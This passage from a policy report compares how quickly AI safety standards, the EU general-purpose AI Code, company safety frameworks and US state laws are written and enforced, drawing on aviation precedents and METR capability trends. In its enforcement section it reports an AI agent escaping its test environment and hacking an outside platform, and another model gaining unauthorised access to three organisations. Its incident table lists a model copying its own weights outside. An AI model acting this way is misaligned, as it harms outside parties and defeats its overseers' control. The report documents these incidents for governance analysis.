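This method suits frequent revision because the committee can add a newly discovered hazard to the list without rewriting the rest. Its weakness is that the company proposes its own limits, as under ISO/IEC 42001. But under UL 4600 the company has to defend those limits with evidence about the product, so an assessor can challenge more than whether the company followed its own procedures.

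### Would AI developers want the same text?

Browser makers have a strong commercial reason to follow a shared standard. If websites start using a new attribute and one browser ignores it, that browser's users will notice and may switch to another. Public tests also quickly show which browser is at fault.

Companies often have to pay for safety standards that mainly benefit other people. For example, a new cybersecurity test might cost each AI developer $5 million per model and prevent an average of $40 million in damage. If only $2 million of that damage would have fallen on the developer, each company would lose $3 million by adopting the test, although society would gain $35 million. Under WHATWG's rule that no implementer may be opposed, a single developer could block the test.

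Developers may still support such a test if customers demand it, if it helps them in court, or if they would accept the burden as long as their competitors had to bear it too. This usually happens only when a law, a contract or an insurer makes the standard more than voluntary.

Insurers have helped develop safety standards before. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories, now UL, in 1894 because electrical equipment was causing fires. In 1995 UL studied a device that cuts the power when damaged wiring produces sparks. It introduced a standard for the device in late 1996, and the US electrical code required the device in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failures fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, although other improvements probably contributed.

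Some AI standards resemble HTML more closely. Developers and authorities would benefit from shared fields for incident reports or a common format for test results. An editor could revise these standards continuously without making any model harder to release. Limits on dangerous capabilities are different, and the companies that have to meet them shouldn't have the final say on them.

### Certificates and notice periods

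A certificate is hard to interpret if the standard has changed since the audit. If an auditor checks a company in January against a standard that changes every quarter, the certificate will be three versions out of date by December. If the company also replaced its AI model in May, the certificate would describe neither the current requirements nor the current product.

*Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Daniel Schiff, 2026) proposes that standards bodies publish interim versions every six or twelve months, or update a standard continuously with clear version numbers and dates. A certificate could then name the exact versions of the standard and the model. Regular retests between full audits would also help, provided customers can see the results.

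Companies also need time to comply. WHATWG gives at least 14 days' notice before changing the scope of a standard, but ordinary changes to the text apply at once. This works because browser makers aren't fined for being a month behind. But an AI developer that has nearly finished testing a model can't meet a new legal requirement immediately.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises particular editions of standards for medical devices. When it recognises a new edition, it generally sets a date until which manufacturers can still use the old one. AI regulators could do the same, with a shorter period for urgent corrections.

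Long notice periods also make a standard less useful, because the models keep changing. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the length grows over t months by a factor of

2^(t/4)

| Time between editions | Growth in task length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | 8 times |
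| 3 years | 512 times |

C++'s three-year release schedule looks slow compared with the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, though task length doesn't measure danger and the trend may not last three years. With annual editions and six months' notice, a requirement would be 18 months old by the time its successor applied. If the trend held, AI could complete tasks about 23 times as long by then.

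Trout and colleagues conclude that a standard must either be revised as fast as the technology changes or stay abstract, using phrases such as "state of the art" that give companies and auditors little guidance. UL 4600 partly avoids this choice, because the duty to argue for and measure safety can stay the same while the evidence changes. But an assessor still needs current knowledge to judge that evidence.

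### Dated and undated references in law

A law that cites the 2026 edition of a standard may still require an obsolete test in 2030. An undated reference, which always means the current edition, avoids this. But if developers persuaded the committee to weaken a test, the law would become weaker too.

US federal agencies can't avoid this choice by citing "the latest edition", because a regulation that incorporates an outside document covers only the edition approved at the time. In the EU, citing a standard usually takes 1.2 years, so if JTC 21 published a new edition every six months, two newer editions would already exist when the first gained legal effect.

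Denicola's double citation would help readers but wouldn't settle which text prevails in a dispute. A law would have to make the dated snapshot binding until the regulator approved a newer one. The regulator could speed up approval by reviewing each draft while the committee is writing it, as the Commission already does for the AI Act, and then accepting or rejecting the final text by a fixed date.

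Trout and colleagues describe a different proposal, in which governments would license private organisations to write standards and test AI products. If a product passed, its developer would be presumed to have met their legal duty of care. The government could revoke the licence of an organisation that did poor work. Standards could change often without a new law each time, but the government would still be delegating a great deal of power. The regulator would need enough expertise to recognise a weak test before an accident exposed it.

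### Who can keep up with a living standard

A standard that is always open to revision favours people who are paid to follow it. A large developer can assign an employee to read every proposed change, while a consumer group might have one expert for a dozen standards. Computerworld likened outside contributors to HTML to concerned citizens at a city council meeting, who may speak but have little power. The dispute over DOM 4.1 showed how much power the browser makers had even when the formal membership was much broader.

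Schiff suggests paying stipends, subsidising travel and holding separate sessions for members of the public. Fixed release dates would also help small organisations take part, because they could concentrate on the few weeks when the committee decides what goes into each release. An AI standard could keep a public record of changes, as WHATWG does, but have appeals decided by people who don't work for developers, so that outsiders could influence important decisions as well as see them.

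### Task forces and audit standards boards

Schiff also wants rapid-response task forces to monitor AI and propose amendments to existing standards. Standards bodies, governments or civil society groups could set up these task forces and include regulators and members of the public as well as technical experts. He acknowledges that standards bodies would have to change some of their rules, and that constant revision could reduce the stability and rigour that make standards useful.

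A task force could write a new test in weeks, but under current ISO/IEC rules an amendment would still have to go through the ordinary drafting and voting stages. The task force would therefore save little time unless it could also issue temporary guidance, as aviation regulators do.

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a permanent board to develop and update auditing methods. It argues that fixed standards become outdated too quickly because developers keep changing both the models and the ways people use them. For example, no audit of the early language models tested whether they could pursue long plans by themselves, but in early 2023 a program called AutoGPT linked several copies of a model together to pursue such plans.

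The questions in a fixed test can also leak into a model's training data, and the model then scores well without being safer. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim et al., 2025) mentions the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, to which OpenAI had undisclosed access. A permanent board could keep some tests secret and replace them regularly.

The board would set broad principles, such as transparency about how developers train their models, and supplement them with minimum rules and guidance on new cases. Specialist groups would cover fields such as medicine. Manheim and colleagues base the board partly on the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules. FASB's members work full time and must cut ties with their former employers, and much of its funding comes from fees on listed companies. This makes FASB more independent than a committee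 of volunteers whose employers pay for their time.

But a permanent board isn't necessarily fast. FASB and its international counterpart started work in 2002 on a common rule for when companies should record revenue, and published it in 2014. FASB also has a task force for narrower, more urgent questions, so an AI board might need one too. Manheim and colleagues accept that a board wouldn't by itself prevent industry from capturing the rules, but they expect that working openly would make a lack of progress easier to see.

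### AIUC-1: an AI standard revised every quarter

At least one AI standard, AIUC-1, already has a fixed quarterly revision cycle. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes the standard, which launched in 2025 and covers companies that sell or use AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Trout and colleagues compared it with three alternatives. They expect ISO/IEC 42001 to be revised about every five years and the US government's risk management framework every few years. They found no stated schedule for STAR for AI, a certification scheme from the Cloud Security Alliance.

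AIUC-1 is also more specific than ISO/IEC 42001. It requires safeguards against hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and requires agents to reach certain scores in standard tests. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't mention hallucinations and only requires a company to define and document its own checks.

Three of the comparison's authors, including Trout, work for AIUC. They disclose this and say they used the same criteria for all four documents, while the other authors took no position on AIUC-1's merits. The comparison also includes AIUC-1's disadvantages, such as the burden on companies and the difficulty of following a standard that keeps changing.

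AIUC is a start-up with a strong commercial interest in the standard. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC raised $15 million in a first round led by investor Nat Friedman's firm, and that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann also invested. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, also reports that more than 100 security executives from large companies contributed to the standard. Their advice is useful, but it doesn't make AIUC-1 a consensus standard, because AIUC isn't a recognised standards body and the advisers' employers are mostly potential customers.

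In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. It also accredits the auditors, whom the certified companies choose. He compares this with the credit rating agencies, whose customers paid for their own ratings and often got inflated ones before the 2008 financial crisis.

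AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes damage. This argument is reasonable for ordinary accidents but less convincing for disasters. According to Trout and colleagues, current AI policies pay at most $50 million, so an insurer loses no more from a $5 billion accident than from a $50 million one.

Buyers also have to check what a certificate covers. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides which product to submit. The full audit is annual, but AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest results.

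The standard does not cover the companies that supply the underlying models, so AIUC can update its requirements for a customer-service agent every three months without having to decide whether the frontier model inside it was safe to release.

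## Codes of practice, government guidance and company frameworks

Developers of frontier models already work under written rules that no standards body has agreed on. The European Commission has endorsed a code of practice, three American states have passed laws, and several large developers publish their own safety frameworks. Most of these documents took months to write, and some governments have found ways to turn such documents into formal standards.

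### Drafting the EU Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers one way to meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The AI Office, part of the Commission, organised the drafting. It alone enforces those duties, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

According to the European Commission, the office invited participants on 30 July 2024. Work began on 30 September, and IEU Monitoring (2024) reported the first draft on 14 November. Two more drafts followed. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, about two months later than planned, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. The process took 345 days from invitation to publication. EN 18286, the European quality management standard, took four days longer just to get from public consultation to citation.

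The AI Office chose thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. More than 1,400 people and organisations took part, and the experts received over 1,600 written submissions, according to the European Commission. Participants could comment in meetings or in writing within two weeks, but they had no vote on the text. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the Code was adequate.

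### What signatories promise

The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), each signatory must write a framework for managing these risks. The framework must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and explain why staying within them keeps the risk acceptable. The signatory must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

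Before releasing a model, the developer identifies the risks, tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm could be, and compares the result with its risk tiers. It may release the model only if the risk is acceptable after allowing for a safety margin.

In the example of the certified company, the model completed 45 of 100 simulated attacks, just under the company's own limit of 50. The Code requires the company to consider that its tests may miss some of what the model can do. If outsiders had got earlier models to complete ten more attacks than the company's tests suggested, a reasonable estimate for this model would be 55. The company would then have to add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

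The developer sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. The report has to justify the decision to release the model, describe the conditions under which the justification would fail, and include at least five random samples from each relevant test. Independent evaluators must also get free access to the model after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

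Signatories must report serious incidents as well. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights to an outside computer | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
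| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The Code sets no limit on dangerous capabilities, so the company could still have chosen a tier of 90 attacks. But it would have had to defend that choice to a regulator who could see the test results, which makes the Code stricter than ISO/IEC 42001.

The Code also relies heavily on the phrase "state of the art". Signatories must test models with methods that are at least state of the art, so the requirement becomes stricter as methods improve, without amendments to the text. Trout and colleagues' criticism of such phrases applies here too, because a developer and the AI Office may disagree about which methods qualify.

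### Review and legal force

The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu had recommended reviews at a similar interval, plus emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. The Commission has said only that it may propose a streamlined process.

Other parts of the system change faster. Developers must reassess their frameworks at least once a year and generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. The Commission can also publish guidance on how to interpret the existing text, much as aviation authorities do with position papers. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), issued in October, provides a checklist for one commitment, which covers who inside a company is responsible for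 risk.

If the Commission revises the Code, signatories will have to decide whether to sign the new version, and they can withdraw at any time, as the European Commission explains. The AI Office therefore has a reason to avoid changes that would drive important developers away.

Following the Code doesn't give a developer the presumption of conformity, which the European Commission describes as unique to harmonised standards. The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Since the Commission hasn't requested a standard for general-purpose models, no developer can currently get the presumption.

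Signing still has practical advantages. The AI Office concentrates on whether signatories keep their commitments. Developers that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply, and the Office expects them to explain how, for example by comparing their measures with the Code's. It also warns that they may get more requests for information and for access to their models.

### Who signed

The first list of signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had 26 companies, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). A later list on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The page gives no reason for the shorter list, though it includes a warning that some signatories may not appear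 immediately.

On 18 July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, according to Khayat's *AI Act a look back at the controversial publication*. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba aren't on the later list of signatories either. The AI Act applies to all four companies if they offer their models in the EU, but the AI Office can't hold them to the code's commitments because they didn't sign it.

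### Enforcement since August 2026

During the first year, the AI Office treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

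Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety work matched the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and developers of the most advanced models got extra questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the office as very cooperative until then in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

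The first difficult cases involve an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026).

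Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question about models that escape during tests. The Code's signatories, who include both companies, do promise to manage risks during development and to continue developing a model only if the risks are acceptable. But the Commission says the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. So if the exemption applies, this promise may be hard to enforce before release, when a model is most likely to escape from a test.

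Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November the Commission was still gathering information. It had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

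Two years after participants were invited, the Code had an enforcement authority with the power to fine. A harmonised standard takes 6.1 years on average, though it offers more legal protection than the Code.

### Company safety frameworks

The Code could build on frameworks that some developers had already written. In each one, a company names capabilities that would make a model too dangerous to develop or release without further safeguards, and promises to add the safeguards or stop. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025.

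Each company decides what its framework contains and when to change it, so it can make revisions quickly. Anthropic issued new versions in October 2024, March 2025, May 2025 and February 2026, an average of about one every seven months. OpenAI replaced its first version after 16 months. Google DeepMind revised its framework in February and September 2025.

Google DeepMind had promised to review the safety case for a model above certain capability thresholds before releasing it to the public. In September, it revised its framework to extend these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. This closed an important gap, since a model can cause harm inside a company before any customer has access to it.

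In May 2025 Anthropic revised its safety framework to narrow the range of attackers that its next level of security had to withstand, leaving out sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that level of security. The original goal may have been unrealistic, but an outside standards committee would have been very unlikely to change a requirement so soon before a company had to meet it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards, arguing that pausing alone could let less careful developers take the lead.

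Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, collects earlier criticisms of the frameworks. Many of their thresholds were vague. For example, OpenAI's first framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which careful reviewers could interpret differently. The frameworks also differed so much that outsiders couldn't easily compare companies, and they lacked clear rules for regular updates. The EU Code has since addressed this last problem for its signatories by requiring a yearly assessment and a record of changes.

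### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 legally requires large developers of frontier models, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework. The governor signed the bill on 29 September 2025, less than nine months after its introduction, and it took effect in January 2026. Developers must review their frameworks every year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

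Under the law, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once the company publishes it. The law does not limit models' capabilities. The fines give outsiders some protection against broken promises, but they are also a reason for companies to promise less.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires developers to publish frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

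In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described that month as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

A legislature has to amend these laws to change their basic duties, but each company can revise its framework whenever it likes, so a test can change without a new law. The weakness is that companies write the frameworks, which contain most of the technical rules.

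### Government guidance and industry reports

Government institutes publish more neutral advice, but nobody has to follow it. In October 2023 the British government issued a guide to emerging safety practices for frontier AI. It recommended defining risk thresholds through "specific, testable observations", so that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. None of the state laws requires thresholds to be defined this way.

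In the United States, NIST published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models in July 2024 and a second draft in January 2025. NIST asks for comments but has sole control over the text, so it could revise the draft within six months, about the time ISO allows for comments and a vote on two successive drafts.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has published reports on how to apply safety frameworks, including a 2025 series on tests of dangerous capabilities, risk thresholds, safeguards and outside assessments. The reports can draw on the companies' unpublished experience, but they have no legal force, and the Forum's members have a stake in what counts as good practice.

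The Forum doesn't regard such reports as a permanent substitute for standards. At a panel in February 2026, its director, Chris Meserole, argued that the field's best practices should start to "graduate into actual formal standards", according to Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026). Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind added that standards were needed because lawmakers had already referred to ones that did not exist. Her company had paid little attention to standards in the past, she said, but now needed them to comply.

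### From a quick document to a formal standard

Pistillo, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, proposed a way to do this in January 2025. Developers would first agree through the Forum on a list of skills that a model needs before it can do something very dangerous. To break into a company's network without human help, for example, a model might have to find a weakness, write code to exploit it and move from one computer to another. A national or international standards body would then refine the list, and company frameworks and laws could cite the result. The American project INCITS 594202x, which the Forum supports, could now take on this work.

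In March 2025, NIST began piloting a different method, called "zero drafts", to write preliminary texts with public input and then give them to a standards body for its usual consensus procedure. The first subjects were how to test AI systems and how to document models and their data. A zero draft could save a committee the difficult early months when it has no text to discuss, but it can't prevent later disagreements, and the committee may rewrite the text completely.

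Britain and China have already completed this process:

| | United Kingdom and ETSI | China |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Cybersecurity of AI | Safety of generative AI services |
| Quick document | Government code of practice, 31 January 2025 | Technical document TC260-003, 29 February 2024 |
| Formal text | Specification TS 104 223, April 2025; European standard EN 304 223, December 2025 | National standard GB/T 45654-2025, 25 April 2025 |
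| Time between them | About 3 months to the specification, 11 to the standard | 14 months |

The British government asked for views on its code in May 2024, and the European standard followed about 19 months later. ETSI, which mainly writes telecommunications standards, is one of the three standards bodies the EU recognises. It moved quickly because the text it received was nearly finished and had already gone through a public consultation. It also published a technical specification first, so developers had something to use while the national bodies considered the full standard.

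The British text covers security from a system's design to its disposal, but doesn't specify how dangerous a model may be. EN 304 223 also gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The Commission requested a separate cybersecurity standard for the Act from CEN and CENELEC.

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote its technical document to support rules for generative AI that had taken effect in August 2023. Unlike most of the Western documents, it contains pass marks. A provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and in a manual check of 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. These thresholds make it easy to tell whether a model passed, but a model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers. The tests also deal mainly with illegal, discriminatory or politically forbidden content and would be of little use for judging whether a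 model could escape from a test environment.

The national standard is formally voluntary, but the authorities can use it when they assess a service before its public launch. Providers had been working with its predecessor for more than a year, so regulators could learn from that experience before they finalized the text, as with multicore processors in aircraft.

### Who decides and who checks

Critics can object that these documents appear quickly because fewer parties have a say and developers judge themselves. This is only partly true of the EU Code, which had far more participants in its drafting than JTC 21 has. The Code was faster because thirteen people could settle a disagreement without having to win a vote. A committee that needs broad support might have produced a text that more developers accepted, but it also might not have finished yet.

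The objection applies much more strongly to company frameworks. A company that has spent a great deal on a model sets the limit, runs many of the tests and decides whether the result is good enough. It can also change the limit when a model comes close to it. The Code reduces this problem but still depends on information from developers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups warned in November 2026 that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify test results and the computing power used in training.

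Supporters of the faster documents can reply that outside audits and legal duties protect against a company's self-interest even without an expert committee. An auditor can compare a company's records with its promises, and a regulator can demand the original test data. The AI Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and gets scientific advice from a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

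This reply is convincing only if the auditors and regulators have enough people and expertise. In July 2026, the EU announced an enforcement team of 38 (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The campaign group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). By October 2026, the Commission also faced criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

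Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that most were weaker in testing, verification and accountability than in setting up institutions. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment relies on public information, so it may miss some confidential work.

Auditors also need test methods and thresholds that the company didn't choose, so that they can judge the company's limits. If they check only whether a company followed its own framework, they will approve a company that set a reckless limit and stayed within it. Illinois auditors will start work in 2028, and the planned ISO/IEC specification on testing may not include any thresholds.

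## How the delays compare and where the time went

The table can compare the aircraft and AI cases because each began with an authority's written concern and ended, or should end, with a standard or final guidance. The lag is the time from the concern to the standard or guidance. For frontier AI, the lag starts with the British government's October 2023 guide, although another authority may have raised the concern earlier.

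| Case | Ordinary commercial use | First written concern | First interim guidance | Final standard or guidance | Official recognition | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object-oriented programming in aircraft | 1990s | January 2000 | January 2000 | December 2011 | July 2013 (US), September 2013 (Europe) | 11 years 11 months |
| Model-based development in aircraft | 1980s | February 2003 | Project papers before 2011 | December 2011 | July 2013 (US), September 2013 (Europe) | 8 years 10 months |
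| Multicore processors in aircraft, Europe | From 2001 | 2014 | 2014 | January 2022 | January 2022 | 7–8 years |
| Multicore processors in aircraft, US | From 2001 | 2014 | 2014 | January 2024 | January 2024 | 9–10 years |
| Machine learning in aircraft | 2010s | 2020 | December 2021 | Due December 2026 | None yet | 6–7 years, if on time |
| EU AI Act, quality management | 2010s | 2021 | Late | July 2026 | October 2026 | About 5 years |
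| EU AI Act, other high-risk duties | 2010s | 2021 | Late | None as of October 2026 | None | More than 5 years so far |
| Frontier AI | Late 2022 | October 2023 | October 2023 | None | None | 3 years so far |

The lags seem to be getting shorter, from almost twelve years for object orientation to about five for the first AI Act standard. But the newer documents cover less, since ED-324 stops at Level C and EN 18286 deals only with quality management. The standards for the other high-risk duties will have longer lags, because their committee started at the same time and is still working.

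EN 18286 took almost 41 months to go from the Commission's request in May 2023 to citation. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Adoption took just under 38 of those months, slightly more than the 36 ISO now allows for the same part of the process.

The delay for frontier AI could be close to the multicore delay. SC 42's safety document might not reach its final vote until mid-2031, almost eight years after the British guide.

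### Four causes of delay

The next table assigns each period to its main cause. The causes overlap, so the figures are rough. Recognition comes after the lag, but it matters to anyone waiting to use the standard.

| Case | Missing knowledge | Waiting for formal work to open | Drafting and voting | Recognition afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object orientation | About 4 years | Up to 1 year | Nearly 7 years | 1 year 7 months (US) |
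| Model-based development | Little | About 2 years | Nearly 7 years | 1 year 7 months (US) |
| Multicore, Europe | 2–3 years | Almost 4 years | 1 year 3 months | None |
| Multicore, US | 2–3 years | Almost 4 years | 3 years 3 months | None |
| Machine learning in aircraft | About 1 year | None | 5 years 8 months, if on time | Not known |
| EN 18286 | Little | About 2 years | 3 years 2 months | 3 months |

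Missing knowledge was a real obstacle for object orientation. Hayhurst and Holloway reported that one session of the NASA and FAA workshop in March 2003, more than three years after CAST-4, produced 51 questions about whether to use the technique at all. Some were basic, such as whether anyone could test object-oriented software adequately and which errors were unique to it. A committee that began drafting in 2000 would have faced the same questions with even less information. The FAA's research on test coverage ended only in 2007, so part of the drafting time was also research time.

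There was less to learn about models, because Airbus had used them for years. The authorities mostly had to wait for a revision of DO-178B to open and then for the committee to finish it.

Regulators settled the technical text on multicore processors fairly early, then took almost four years to open a consultation on it. This may be partly because CAST, the group that wrote the text, stopped work. The FAA says CAST has been inactive since October 2016 and that regulators now work directly with industry on technical topics. The FAA doesn't link this to the delay, but the people most likely to push the text forward may no longer have been working on it.

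The AI standards have spent most of their time in drafting. The aviation committee existed before EASA published its first roadmap, so it didn't have to wait for formal work to open. EN 18286 had to wait for the Commission. CEN and CENELEC say they can't begin drafting a harmonised standard until the Commission's request is complete.

Committees spend far more time working out what to write and answering comments than they do on formal voting, which accounts for little of the delay in any of these cases.

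### What a faster procedure could remove

A faster procedure could remove most of the waiting. Regulators could also prepare to recognise a standard while the committee is still drafting it. For object orientation, these two changes would have saved up to a year before the revision opened and nineteen months after publication. Publishing the supplement separately, instead of holding it for the rest of DO-178C, could have saved up to two more years. Together, these changes could have saved up to a little under five of the thirteen and a half years between CAST-4 and FAA recognition. For models, the saving would have been about three and a half years out of ten.

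Regulators could have saved the most time on multicore processors, almost four years in Europe and nearly six in the United States, though they used some of that time to learn from real projects.

Removing the waits would have saved less time on EN 18286. The Commission could have sent its request earlier, but JTC 21 was already drafting for a law that kept changing, and an earlier start would have meant doing more of the drafting before the law was settled. Without any waiting, drafting and adoption would still have taken more than three years.

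The Commission's proposed reform would also save about a third of the time, according to an estimate that EUbusiness reported. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which supports open-source software, and lists "limited adaptation to fast-moving technologies" among the problems with the current rules.

New rules can reduce waiting time, but they can't give a committee knowledge it lacks. A tight deadline may make the result worse if members who don't know the answer settle for a vague requirement. An intermediate document would be more helpful then. CEN-CENELEC is introducing new types of consensus document for emerging areas where a full standard would take longer. A committee could use one of these to publish what it already knows and add the rest later.

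### Ten doublings in one project

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress by their time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the models attempt the same ones. For each model it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and the time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how difficult a task is rather than how long the model works, since models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

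In METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A 36-month ISO project would therefore span ten doublings:

2^(36/3.6) = 2¹⁰ = 1,024

The best public models now reach up to 27 hours. Multiplying that by 1,024 gives about 27,600 hours, or almost 14 years of full-time work.

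This calculation is not a forecast, because it assumes that the doubling time will stay the same for three years. Small errors in the doubling time also have a large effect on the result. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Even so, a doubling time 10% longer would reduce the factor from 1,024 to about 550, and one 10% shorter would raise it to about 2,200. Over eight years, roughly the European lag for multicore processors, the same formula gives a factor of more than 100 million, which has no practical meaning.

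Equal proportional increases in time horizon are not equally difficult either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people thirty minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take people two minutes. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

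The time horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. At the upper figure, it doubled every 4.2 months. If that pace continued, it would grow about 380-fold during a 36-month project, but this extrapolation is a less reliable guide than the change so far.

Even this comparison is imperfect because METR changed the tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The November update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

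Some critics think the chart exaggerates what models can do in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's figure was growing much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted.

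Naam's comparison matters more for predicting how AI will affect the economy than for setting safety standards. Auditors need clear criteria for success, so a standards committee's tests would probably resemble METR's tasks more than everyday research.

METR's tests show how quickly a task set can become outdated. METR enlarged its set on 29 January 2026, and by 8 May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That is about fourteen weeks, only two more than ISO members normally get to vote on whether to start a project. METR could change the tasks without a vote, but it still took until November to publish results from a harder set.

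### Approval before use and release by default

In aviation, a company can't use a new technique on a certified aircraft without approval, even if the standard for it is late. Suppliers who depart from EASA's multicore guidance, for example, need EASA's approval for each product. CAST also expected a new set of documentation if a supplier had certified equipment with one active core and later wanted to run software on another.

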